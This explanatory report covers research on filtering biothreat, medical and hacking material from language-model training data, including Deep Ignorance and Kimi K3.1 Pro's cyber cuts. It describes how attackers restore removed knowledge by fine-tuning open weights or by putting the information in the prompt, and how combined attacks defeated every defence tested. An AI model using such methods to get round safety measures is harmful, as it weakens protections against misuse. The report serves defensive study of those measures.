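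O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea most directly in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. To build the filter, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strict version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version passed such documents to a small classifier during the final stage and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

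The researchers tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. In the original four-option test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their performance outside biology.

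Someone with a model's weights can try to restore the knowledge by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps, when the test ended. Defences that developers add after the main training run had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

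The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run it could easily continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect finding good training text to be the greater obstacle. The collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to obtain.

Putting the information in the prompt was much more effective. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts could answer easily if they had a particular research abstract. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models did well too. In the notation above, the filter had removed facts from *M*, and the prompt restored them through *U*. Another defence, circuit breaking, stopped models from using the abstract by training them to scramble their internal processing of dangerous text. But no defence or combination of them withstood fine-tuning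 together with a prompt that contained the information.

The researchers note that someone who can search for a passage can also read it without a model's help. That limits what the attacker gains, though a novice might still need the model to explain or apply the passage.

Filtering training data seems to work less well against tendencies than against facts. Other researchers found that removing toxic text sometimes left models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request, whereas scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents.

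### Larger models and unfamiliar subjects

Filtering training data could become less effective in larger models if they learn more from the few dangerous passages that a filter misses. It could also leave a model unable to judge requests about the missing subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) examined both concerns, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects. Rathi and Radford removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

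Filtering worked better on larger models. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. However, larger models also needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to recover the missing ability. Kimi K3 has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment, so it is hard to know which trend would matter more at that scale.

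Models may also be able to learn from very little data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open problem whether models can develop dangerous abilities from harmless data that passes a filter. Instead of finding every dangerous passage, developers can steer dangerous knowledge into a designated part of the network during training and then delete that part. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that this type of method has worked even when developers identified only half of the harmful examples.

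Rathi and Radford's results on judgement were mixed. After training to refuse medical questions, models whose training data had medical tokens removed refused them twice as often as unfiltered models, with no notable increase in refusals on other subjects. The researchers suggest that, to refuse, a model only has to notice that a subject is unfamiliar. But models trained on filtered data struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. A model trained without chemistry could therefore probably learn to refuse the whole subject, but would struggle to tell a student's series of questions from a poisoner's.

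### Hacking skill after the hacking material is gone

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data because the company did not want the open-weight release to extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The released model therefore kept about 83% of the improvement over Kimi K3 (47.7 of 57.2 percentage points).

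The cuts may matter more for attacks with several steps. They doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack required three such tasks and the outcomes were independent, its chance of success would fall from 74% to 53%. An attacker who can retry each step would lose much less.

The effect may be small because hacking relies heavily on general ability. Finding and exploiting a flaw requires reading code, working out what it does and fixing failed attempts, as ordinary programming does. K3.1 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of programming agents, with 65.7% against 66.4%. Digital Today reports that if gains in hacking come from better reasoning and autonomy, AISI expects them to appear in several companies' models. Developers who want a good programming assistant cannot remove these skills, just as software defenders could not remove addition and copying from programs.

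The other explanation is that K3.1 Pro retained specific knowledge about attacks. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so it may have kept what K3 had already learned. The later training may also have taught it to use that knowledge better, and the filter may have missed some material. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so no knowledge carried over from an earlier model.

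Researchers could separate these explanations by training a model from scratch on data without hacking material, then giving copies of it increasing amounts of ordinary programming practice. They would need to check the data for security advice, which programming examples can include. If general ability is enough, the copies' hacking scores should rise with their programming scores. If K3.1 Pro depended on retained knowledge, the hacking scores should stay low until researchers add the missing hacking material.

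An easier test would compare the released Kimi model with the version trained without cuts on two groups of equally difficult flaws. Attackers' articles and public exploits would cover the techniques needed for one group but not the other. If the cuts removed specific knowledge and left general skill intact, the released model should do worse than the other version mainly on the flaws that need documented techniques. If it still did well on those flaws but poorly on the ones that need undocumented techniques, retained knowledge would more likely explain its high score.
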